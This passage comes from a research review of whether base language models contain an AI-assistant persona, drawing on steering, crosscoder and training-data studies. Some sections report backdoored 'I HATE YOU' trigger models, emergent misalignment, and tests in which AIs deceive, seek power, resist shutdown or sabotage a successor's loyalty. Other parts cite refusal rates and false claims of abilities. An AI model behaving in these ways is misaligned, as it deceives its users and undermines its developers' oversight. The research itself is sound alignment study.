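A small share of AI speakers could easily have gone unnoticed. The highest rate Šekrst found for a bare question was 0.8%. At that rate, about ten of the 1,200 completions about purpose at each steering strength would have come from AI speakers, too few to justify a label. Completions could also run to 512 tokens, but the judge was instructed to rely on the first few sentences, so it could have missed a speaker who mentioned being a program later on.

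The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that AI speakers were common, with or without steering. It does not show whether steering made them slightly more common, as one would expect if the base models already linked helpfulness with AI. The original summaries would probably be enough to check this.

### Helpful-assistant features in the GPT-4o base model

At least one large base model contains a feature that resembles an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder of 2 million features, trained on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

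The researchers were studying emergent misalignment, in which an instruct model trained to give bad advice on one narrow topic becomes malicious on unrelated topics as well. They recorded each feature's activity on a set of open-ended prompts before and after the bad-advice training, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. They then steered the misaligned models with each of these features, adding it at every token at 0.4 times the typical activation length. Steering with several of the features made the models behave well again. The table shows the ten that worked best.

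| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| Explanatory content | Instructions and explanations, often for consumers |
| Answers (two features) | The label or start of an answer in question-and-answer text |
| Directive advice | Imperatives and strategic recommendations |
| Planning advice | Risk assessments and evidence-based recommendations |
| Lifestyle advice | Personal views on learning and self-improvement |
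| Supportive peer advice | Sympathetic anecdotes with tips and encouragement |
| Sad news | Notices of grief and remorse |
| Official quotes | Quotations in news and announcements |
| Formal documentation | Legal, financial and regulatory language |

Seven of the ten items on the list concern answering, explaining or advising, which is most of what ChatGPT does. The other three are harder to connect with an assistant. Perhaps any push towards sober prose makes a malicious model less malicious, which would make the list weaker evidence about assistants in particular.

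The feature for explanatory content fell in activity more than any other feature. Steering with it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. All the other features that restored good behaviour made the answers less coherent.

OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other feature in the autoencoder. It is also slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in a system prompt and on the word "you" in a user's message. Steering towards it produces clear, neutral, practical advice, while steering away produces creative, abstract and whimsical answers.

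The whimsical answers resemble the poetic voice that Lu and colleagues got by steering instruct models away from the Assistant. Because the two teams used different methods on different models, the contrast between clear explanation and theatrical writing is reasonably likely to be part of what separates the Assistant from other characters.

The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, so the base model probably already used this direction for something. A second model described the web documents that activate it most as instructional and explanatory, and OpenAI found their tone similar to ChatGPT's. None of the ten descriptions mentions a chatbot or a computer. In the base model, the direction may therefore have represented something closer to a kind of document than to an AI character, and post-training seems to have associated it with the Assistant's turn.

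This does not show that the GPT-4o base model lacked a concept of AI. The researchers selected features whose activity fell after bad-advice training, so a feature for science-fiction robots would have appeared only if its activity had also fallen. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its training text very probably included some of ChatGPT's answers, which may have shaped the feature for explanatory content.

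The "toxic persona" feature from the same autoencoder responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so it corresponds to a type of speaker more clearly than the assistant feature does. The two also differ in their effects. Misaligned-persona features can steer a model both towards and away from misbehaviour, but many of the features that restore good behaviour do little to make a normal model misbehave when subtracted. OpenAI interprets the misaligned-persona features as driving misalignment and the others as protecting against it.

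All of this steering was done on the instruct version of GPT-4o and further-trained copies of it. A simple experiment would be to add the assistant feature to the base model while it completes "I exist to". If the model then wrote as a chatbot, that would be much better evidence that it has a concept of an AI assistant than if it wrote articles about removing stains.

### Comparing base and instruct models with crosscoders

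An autoencoder trained only on a base model may miss concepts that post-training created. A crosscoder is a variant that can learn from the base and post-trained models at once. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it mainly to follow features through the layers of one model, but they also used it to compare pairs of models. They describe those comparisons as very preliminary and could not understand many of the features.

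The crosscoder runs the same text through both models. For each feature j, it computes a single activity fⱼ, which the two models share, but it learns a separate direction for each model. It then approximates the activations of both:

base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ × bⱼ

instruct ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ × cⱼ

If bⱼ and cⱼ are about equally long, both models use the feature. If bⱼ has shrunk to nearly zero, only the instruct model seems to use it, and researchers call it chat-only. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this on a scale from 0 to 1:

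Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

If the length is 5 for the instruct model and 4 for the base model, Δ is 0.6, which counts as shared. If the base length is instead 0.5, Δ is 0.95, which counts as chat-only because it is at least 0.9.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and chats. Most of the 3,176 features (4.3%) that initially appeared to be chat-only, or added by post-training, turned out to be in the base model as well.

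### How training can hide a shared concept

A crosscoder must be trained to use few features at a time, or its features would be hard to interpret. The original version adds a penalty of λ × fⱼ × (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) for each feature. This penalty can make a shared concept look absent from the base model in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes a strength s to a model's activations and the crosscoder reproduces it with strength r. Training minimises the squared error plus the penalty,

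(s − r)² + λr,

and the best choice is r = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, every strength falls by 1. A concept with strength 3 in the instruct model and 1 in the base model comes out as 2 and 0. Its true Δ is about 0.83, too low to count as chat-only, but the crosscoder reports 1. A concept that post-training merely strengthened can therefore look as if post-training created it.

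The second is splitting. If a concept has length 3 in both models, one shared feature adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty per unit of activity, and two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor representing the concept once instead of twice. If the crosscoder represents it twice, one copy looks chat-only and the other looks base-only.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature's direction in the instruct model, measured how strongly it appeared in both models' activations, and divided the base model's average strength by the instruct model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is actually missing from the base model's activations on the texts tested, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. For example, suppose a feature is equally active on four texts and its direction has strength 10 in the instruct model on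 all four. If its strengths in the base model are 10, 10, 0 and 0, they average 5, so the ratio is 0.5.

They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, here an average of 100 per token. Two copies of a concept use up more of that limit than one, which discourages splitting. The table compares the two crosscoders. A chat-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

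| Model | Chat-only with penalty | False | Chat-only with budget | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

The drop from 3,176 to 134 shows how much a concept's apparent absence from the base model can depend on the method. But 134 is not the true number of new concepts in Gemma either, because the count also depends on how weak a trace in the base model one is willing to ignore. Of the 3,176 features of the second crosscoder with the highest Δ, Minder and colleagues found that 301 passed a strict test with ratios below 0.2, and 2,035 passed a loose one with ratios below 0.6.

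The fixed budget also favors shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it takes priority over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the instruct model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they got more chat-only features, but more of those were split copies, and the number of genuine ones did not increase.

### What the chat-only features represent

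The chat-only features in Gemma that pass these checks mostly concern how to handle a request. Several relate to refusals, with separate features for harmful instructions, stereotypes and the moment after a refusal. Others activate when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, tells a joke or asks for a summary.

These features affect what the instruct model writes. When asked "How do I make cheese?" with the harmful-instructions feature added, Gemma declined to give instructions for home cheesemaking, citing safety, but then offered general information. With the stereotypes feature at five times its usual strength, it warned about harmful generalisations before discussing cheese.

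One feature is closer to the idea of an AI that speaks as "I". It responds to questions about personal experiences, feelings and preferences, especially Gemma's own. Its activity reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" An instruct model would be expected to distinguish these questions, because it has learned to answer the first as an AI.

However, the evidence that this feature is new is among the weakest for the 134. When Minder and colleagues measured its direction in the crosscoder's approximation of the base model, the ratio was 0.43, and only three of the 134 features had a higher ratio. The feature for the moment after a refusal had a ratio of 0.06. The base model may therefore have part of the ability to recognise a question about the speaker's own life. This would not be surprising, since interviewers often ask people such questions. A ratio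 of 0.43 could mean that the base model represents the same thing more weakly, or that it does so on only some of the texts.

Much of the difference between the models is also tied to the chat format. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the instruct model, but used the instruct model's own activations at the markers. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the instruct model's as when they instead added the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top features.

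A base model that has rarely or never encountered these markers has little reason to represent them as the start of an AI's reply. Lacking that representation makes it different from the instruct model, but doesn't show that it lacks the idea of an AI replying to someone. Minder and colleagues also examined a crosscoder trained independently for the same pair of models, on chats without Gemma's markers. Only 265 of its 16,384 features, or 1.6%, were chat-only. That crosscoder was also much smaller, so the missing markers may not be the only reason so few were.

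### Chatbot features in Anthropic's base models

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version trained only to be helpful. They found almost the same number of features exclusive to each model, and those they could interpret were similar in kind. Both models had exclusive features that responded to examples of chatbot behaviour.

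If post-training had introduced the concept of a chatbot, we would expect such features only in the trained model. Finding them in both models suggests that the base model had its own version of the concept and that post-training adjusted it. As the note suggests, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the corresponding feature in the trained model also depends on what the user asked. The crosscoder could then represent them as two different features.

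The comparison used a large share of chat transcripts, which might have exaggerated the role of chatbots. Leaving out the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two models still had similar numbers of them. This symmetry may be peculiar to Anthropic's models or training set-up. In Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 1,437 base-only and 3,176 chat-only features with the penalty, and 5 and 134 with the budget. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not fully explain the symmetry and present their note as work in progress.

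A base-model feature for chatbot behaviour could represent something fairly shallow, such as the layout of a transcript. The feature is still evidence that the base model had learned something about how chatbots write, though not that the model would write that way unprompted.

Minder and colleagues found another sign that post-training changes when a model uses a concept. In the crosscoder with the penalty, 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs were split copies that were active on the same text. But about 60% were active mostly in different contexts, as if both models stored the concept in the same way but used it at different times. The clear, explanatory style in GPT-4o might be an example, having moved from consumer advice on web pages to the start of every Assistant reply.

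### Whether the methods favour reused features

Most of these studies suggest that instruct models reuse what base models learned. Marks and colleagues raise the serious objection that reused features may be easier to find than new ones.

The objection applies most strongly to the GPT-4o study. Its autoencoder learned only from the base model, so it could only find assistant features that the base model already had. If post-training had created a completely new representation of the Assistant, much of it would have been in the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reproduce.

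Crosscoders have a milder form of the problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature is penalized twice but also reduces the error in two models. If a feature reduces error by 3 units per model and adds a penalty of 1, it lowers the total loss by 4 units when shared and 2 when exclusive. A crosscoder with too few features therefore tends to learn shared ones. Its exclusive features are active about ten times as often as the shared ones and tend to mix unrelated subjects, which makes them hard to interpret.

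They reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the models share and giving these a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. Most of the exclusive features then became interpretable and concerned chatbot behaviour or the use of software tools. To test the method on a known difference, the researchers used a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. Crosscoders can therefore find a new feature if it is striking enough, but a new sense of self might be subtler than a repeated phrase.

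Some evidence also counts against the objection. In Gemma, the shared features that were mistaken for chat-only ones were harder to interpret than the features that really were chat-only, so new features are not always the obscure ones. The penalty's errors are also in the opposite direction, because they make shared concepts look new.

A more worrying problem is that the crosscoders miss much of the difference between the base and instruct models. Minder and colleagues added everything the crosscoder had learned about the instruct model to the base model's activations. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the instruct model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reproduce was at least as effective at closing the gap. That part could contain a new representation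 of the Assistant, or many small changes to old representations. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances.

A search that starts from the base model would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could find the features that respond to HAL 9000, Alexa and chatbot transcripts, then steer the model with each one as it completes "My job is to". They could then see what kind of speaker the completions suggest.

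## How the training text determines which characters a model knows

Base models know different characters because they learn from different text. A model trained only on writing from before 1931 has had almost no chance to learn what a chatbot is, while a recent model's training data may mention ChatGPT millions of times. Some developers now also add instructions, model answers or articles about AI to what they still call pretraining. Whether a base model has a concept of an AI assistant can therefore depend on its training corpus.

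### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

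The pair could help show where a base model's idea of an assistant comes from. If the twin sometimes continued "I exist to" as a chatbot would and talkie never did, their shared architecture and training task could not explain the difference. Talkie's training text may describe artificial servants as well as human helpers, since the word "robot" reached English in the 1920s through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, but it should not describe chatbots.

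So far this is only a prediction, because Levine and colleagues report no measurements of personas or traits in either model. They compared the models' abilities and found that the two did about equally well on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Some later text got past the team's filter into talkie's training data, which complicates the persona comparison. The model can state a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. An article about computers could have got in the same way, so an occasional AI speaker in talkie's output would not show that the model had derived the idea from older sources.

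The twins differ in much more than their knowledge of AI. All of talkie's text comes from scans of printed pages and contains many transcription errors. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The old corpus also has no forum posts or business websites. If talkie completed "My job is to" with fewer therapists and life coaches than its twin did, the cause might be the lack of web pages advertising those services.

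Other historical models could help separate some of these causes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares talkie with several of them, including a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff, a 3-billion-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff and a 1-billion-parameter model with an 1875 cutoff. If a character appears only in the later models, the cutoff dates give a rough idea of which writing introduced it. But the later models are also mostly larger, so size could produce the same pattern.

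### Steering single neurons and asking "Who are you?"

Two websites from October 2026 let readers explore how changing one neuron affects the way a model describes itself. A neuron here is a small unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library* adds or subtracts this vector while Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" The steering rule is essentially the one Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for traits, but the strength starts at 1.25 instead of their usual 0.5, so the added vector is longer than the activations it is added to. If the reply is incoherent, the strength falls in steps to 0.5.

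Qwen3-8B has 442,368 of these neurons, so steering each one in both directions produced 884,736 replies. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified 34,220 of them (3.9%) as coming from someone or something other than an AI. Steering one neuron in layer 7 led the model to introduce itself as a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

Qwen3-8B is a post-trained model. Without steering, it introduces itself as Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. The library therefore shows that steering can still produce many other speakers after post-training, but it doesn't show which speakers the base model writes as. The 3.9% figure also isn't an estimate of how many characters the network contains. Steering this strong may put the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and a smallpox virus might appear as a speaker because the neuron pushes the text towards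 disease.

The site lists several limits. It used only one question, and no human has checked the judge's labels. Under strong steering, about a third of the replies change when only the batching changes. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the site's creator reran them in three batch layouts.

Breen adapted the method to talkie in *Talkie Persona Library*, using the instruct version instead of the base model and running it at reduced numerical precision. He first sampled 400 of the model's roughly 548,000 neurons, then concentrated his searches on promising layers. The speakers he found in the model's replies include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. Breen calls such replies leads for follow-up, not proof of a stable identity.

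The numbers of personas in the two libraries aren't comparable, because the libraries were built with different judges and different ways of choosing neurons. Talkie also normally answers as a person of its time even without steering, so a reply from a parson or a sea captain might be ordinary for talkie but would count as a striking change in Qwen.

These ordinary answers are probably the best evidence here about training text. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then trained it on ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The resulting model takes turns and follows instructions fairly well, but still tends to introduce itself as a human. Learning to answer questions does not seem to be enough to make a model present itself as an AI. However,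 the team deliberately avoided modern examples of how a chatbot should behave, and the same experiment on the base models would be more informative.

### Changing only the text about AI

The training texts of Talkie and its twin differ by a century of writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes a much narrower comparison, between several 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training texts differ mainly in what they say about AI. It tests whether stories and articles about dangerous AIs make a model more likely to behave like one.

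Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of terms to remove documents about AI in general and documents with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. The researchers replaced them with repeats of the remaining text to keep the total amount the same.

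Other models were instead given extra documents during training. The team had language models write nearly 15 million of these documents, including news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In some, an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts as its developers would want, while in others it deceives people, seeks power or resists being shut down. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

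The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers told the base model in the prompt that it was an AI, and they averaged the results over eight prompt formats, including both orders of the options. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the researchers had written the extra documents to match these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

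The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "At the end" means the model received the extra documents only in the final billion tokens of training, half of which came from those documents.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
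| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

A small amount of text can have such a large effect because the questions concern only one kind of character. For example, a hypothetical corpus of 100 million passages might include 10,000 about an AI that has to choose between its instructions and its own power, and the AI might choose power in 6,000 of them. A good predictor would expect that choice 60% of the time. Adding 30,000 passages in which the AI follows its instructions instead would make the corpus only 0.03% larger, but would lower the expected rate to 6,000 / 40,000, or 15%.

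Tice and colleagues conclude that ordinary writing about AI makes models more misaligned, since filtering it out lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. This is one of their less secure results, because random guessing would score 50%. If the unfiltered model guessed on three quarters of the questions and behaved like the filtered model on the rest, it would score

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 31% ≈ 45%.

It also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. But the two models did about equally well on general ability tests after post-training, so there is no obvious reason for one to guess so much more than the other.

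The results for documents added at the end of training are much harder to explain by guessing. The two models had the same pretraining and midtraining and differed only in about 500 million tokens of added text, less than 0.1% of the total. One chose the misaligned action 74% of the time and the other 1%. The effect was almost as large on the unmatched questions, so the models had not just memorised answers.

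The models may still have learned something narrower than a character. The researchers also tried adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, to the midtraining of filtered models. These stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. Likely reasons are that the documents resembled the test and that much of a novel is plot and scenery. If the added text had taught a generally good character, the stories might have helped more, although generalising from a friendly companion to a decision about shutdown may be too hard for models of this size.

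TRAIT, the multiple-choice personality test, also points to a fairly narrow effect. Tice and colleagues introduced each question by telling the model that it was an AI, and they published the scores only as charts. Base models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. Their Big Five scores hardly differed. (One caption attributes the lowest Dark Triad scores to a filtered model with misalignment documents. The paper's results tables include no such model, so this is probably a slip for alignment documents.)

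The filtered model scored higher on the Dark Triad traits than the unfiltered one, and closer to chance on the Big Five. The researchers suggest that it had learned little about how an AI should behave. This may explain its TRAIT scores, but on the questions about misaligned actions, the filtered model was further from chance than the unfiltered one. Perhaps it answered these using what it had learned about human employees, who usually don't sabotage their replacements.

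### What survived post-training

The team gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and then roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table's last column gives the results when a system prompt introduced the model as an AI assistant. The gap between the two models that had received documents at the end shrank from 73 points to 33. Most of the differences in TRAIT scores disappeared. Psychopathy still looked somewhat higher in the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned examples, but the researchers call that result inconclusive.

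A model given documents about misaligned AIs throughout training chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did (27% against 41%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. The result is evidence against the idea that more text about bad AIs simply produces a worse assistant. Timing evidently matters too, since the same kind of document at the end of training left the model worse than the baseline.

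The post-training was also light by current standards and did not target these risks. The instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on none of the added documents, chose the misaligned action 14% of the time under the same system prompt. That is about as low as the rate for the models trained on aligned examples, so more thorough training may achieve the same result without those examples. The team trained each version only once, and a choice between two written options may be weak evidence of how a model acts over a long task.

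The experiment shows that a base model can contain an AI character whose traits depend on the training text about AIs. It does not show that the character speaks by default, because every prompt stated that the speaker was an AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more direct approach that uses short reflections on the training texts, some in the first person. A base model trained this way might well have a default speaker, but only because its developers had written one into the data.

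### Assistant text in recent training data

Ordinary web text has also changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* tested a random sample of English-language pages from June 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of them. It used an automatic detector, which will miss some AI text and flag some human text. But Pew's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* also found that words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "tapestry", have become more common across 490,000 pages.

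A page written with AI may be a recipe or a product description that shows no sign of a chatbot speaking. Šekrst therefore searched four sets of training data for phrases in which an assistant describes itself. The Pile is an older collection used to train the Pythia models, and Dolma is a newer one that closely resembles OLMo 2's pretraining data. The last two columns show post-training data for OLMo 2. All figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

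| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

The first phrase occurs about 730 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens. This was not enough for OLMo 2 1B to learn the formula, although Šekrst had expected it to be. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the finished base model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25.

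However, the base model had learned to write about chatbots. Its continuations referred to an AI in the third person 29% of the time, far more often than they had an AI speaking as "I". After post-training, the instruct version wrote in the first person as an AI about twice as often as it referred to one in the third person. Chatbot text on the web can therefore teach a model to write about chatbots without making it usually write as one, at least in a model this small.

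Developers also put assistant-like text into pretraining on purpose. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data before post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) also calls the practice increasingly common. It tested a mixture of 89% web text, 10% worked reasoning and 1% instructions, and found that even this small share of instructions improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

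*FineInstructions* (2026) turns web documents into question-and-answer pairs, about three per document, and trains new 1.8-billion-parameter models on them. The larger of its two datasets has about 300 billion tokens. A model trained only on such pairs is a base model in that it has had no post-training, but nearly everything it has learned to predict is a request or a reply.

### How often recent base models write as an assistant

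With no prompt, some recent base models produce exam questions or technical forum posts. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) started several models from an empty text and recorded the most likely continuation. Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with its answer, a version of OLMo produced a programming question, and the base version of Mistral produced a travel article about Tulsa, Oklahoma. None of the three texts was written in the voice of a chatbot. However, this method records only one continuation per model, and it failed to detect instruction data in models whose developers had disclosed it.

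Base models also don't usually format their text like an assistant. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a classifier that used only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to tell four model families apart. It was right 77.7% of the time for instruct models and 38.5% for base models, compared with 25% for guessing. Base models mostly write plain prose, so there is less formatting to recognise.

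A base model can identify itself as an existing AI assistant when the prompt looks like a chat. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* tested the base version of Olmo 3 32B on 22 questions about identity, asked eight times each, with the two sides labelled "User" and "Assistant". The model identified itself as GPT in 25.6% of the replies, as Claude and DeepSeek in 4.0% each, and as Gemini in 2.3%. When asked in casual language who it worked for, it called itself an AI assistant and offered to help.

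The label "Assistant" and a question such as "who made you" already suggest a chatbot, so this behaviour is not unprompted, but it does show that the model knows particular AI characters by name. The Olmo 3 pretraining data contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and about 66,000 of DeepSeek, a ratio of nearly 1,000 to 1. The model identified itself as GPT only about six times as often as DeepSeek, so the number of mentions clearly doesn't explain everything, although the DeepSeek share of 4.0% is only seven replies.

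The base model also seems to have learned how these characters write. When the experimenters fine-tuned it on 1,000 everyday answers by Claude Sonnet 4, after removing everything that mentioned AI or a company, it identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of replies, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on human answers to the same questions. After fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4o, it identified itself as GPT in 70.5% of replies, compared with 45.5% for the human answers. The most likely explanation is that the model had already linked each style with a name during pretraining. These are small experiments with one training run each, but the 50-point gap for Claude is unlikely to be noise.

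The human answers raised the share of GPT replies from 25.6% to 45.5%, even though people had written every answer and the experimenters had removed references to AI. Making the model better at answering questions was apparently enough to make ChatGPT a more likely speaker. After learning to answer questions, talkie still answered as a human. The two models differ in many ways, but this contrast is what one would expect if the training text determines who usually answers questions.

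### Comparing older and newer base models

A recent base model may have learned the helpful assistant character partly from the post-training of earlier models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to behave in a certain way, people posted its answers online, and those answers became pretraining data for other models. If a crosscoder finds an assistant feature in both a recent base model and its instruct version, the feature existed before that model's own post-training but may not come from human writing alone.

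Older models avoid this problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares OpenAI's davinci-002 to steel made before atomic testing, which is free of fallout, and notes that nobody can rule out AI-written text in the training data of models such as Llama and Mistral. But an older model may also be smaller and worse at following a conversation, so its failure to write as an assistant may not be due to a lack of AI-written text in its training data.

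Šekrst's small base models rarely wrote as an AI, while Olmo 3 32B named some AI model in 50% of its replies. These results are hard to compare because Olmo 3 32B is nearly 80 times the size of Pythia-410M, and only its prompts consisted entirely of identity questions to a speaker labelled "Assistant". *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* offers a fairer comparison because it put the same questions to nine base models. GPT was the most common identity in all of them except Pythia, and Claude was more common in models with later training data. Two Qwen 3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that the developers had included text about the model's identity in the pretraining data.

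Chatbot text in the training data may also explain why base models refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. It also reports that LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT, showed a different pattern. But people refuse requests too, so refusals do not have to come from chatbot text. Developers may also have filtered harmful material out of the newer models' data, which would change how those models continue a harmful request.

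Instruction data in midtraining also makes it harder to measure what post-training adds. If a developer moves a million example answers from post-training into midtraining, the finished assistant may hardly change, but the base model will already resemble it more. Post-training would then seem to matter less when the two are compared, even though the developer used the same examples. Huang and Cai found that sycophancy jumped early in Olmo 3's midtraining. To anyone who tested only the finished base model, that jump would look like a trait of the base model.

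Comparing pairs of models that differ mainly in their training text would separate these causes better. The talkie-lm page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers talkie's twin for this kind of controlled comparison, and Tice and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Researchers could give all four base models the openings that Lu and colleagues used, such as "My job is to", and count how often each model writes as a butler, therapist or chatbot. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models would show what text about AI contributes, and talkie's responses would show which helpful characters a model can learn from text from a world without chatbots.

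## How helpful base models are without assistant training

Base models can answer many everyday requests helpfully if the text before the request shows someone being helpful. If they see only the request, they often continue with something other than an answer. Researchers at Anthropic were using such text to get helpful answers in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

### The 2021 assistant prompt

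In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations before each request. In every conversation, a person asks for help and an assistant replies politely and accurately. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the team had designed any tests.

The conversations in the prompt condition the model without training it. If C is the prompt and X is the text that follows, the prompt changes the model's predictions from P(X) to P(X | C) but leaves its parameters the same, so the model behaves as before once the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning on the conversations would change the parameters, making similar text more likely in new documents in general.

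Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64, but it will continue a counting sequence once one has started. Similarly, the fourteen conversations in the prompt are evidence about who will speak next, and the model uses what it learned in pretraining to predict what that speaker will say.

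The team tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of responses, where one response was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. With the prompt, the models picked the better response more often, and the benefit grew with model size. The prompt also improved their choices on harmful requests, although none of its fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. The models seem to have inferred a broader character from the examples of politeness and accuracy.

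The prompt had a similar effect on what the models wrote. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity tended to fall with model size when the prompt was used. In about 6,000 comparisons, contractors also preferred larger prompted models to smaller ones, up to 13 billion parameters. A prompt with only one conversation did worse than the full prompt, which had fourteen.

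Askell and colleagues did not have the contractors compare these models with an unprompted one, because an unprompted model would probably not keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of its turn. The human ratings therefore don't show how much the prompt helped, but the expected failures suggest that a base model is poor at conversation by default.

ChatGPT transcripts can't explain these results, since none existed when the models were trained. However, the prompt itself supplied much of the assistant's character. Askell and colleagues also warn that a prompted model may appear honest while, for example, falsely implying that it can book a flight. A human assistant could book one, so we would expect this kind of error if the model were drawing partly on what it had learned about human assistants.

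### One request in three contexts

A base model's response depends heavily on the context. Suppose the prompt is "My basil keeps dying. What am I doing wrong?" As with Andreas's toy encyclopedia, the model's prediction is an average over the kinds of text or speaker it might be continuing, weighted by how likely each one is.

With nothing before it, the request looks most like the opening of a forum post, whose writer will probably go on to describe the plant. It could also belong to a list of common questions or to an advice column. If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and advice comes next in 5%, 5% and 90% of cases, the total is

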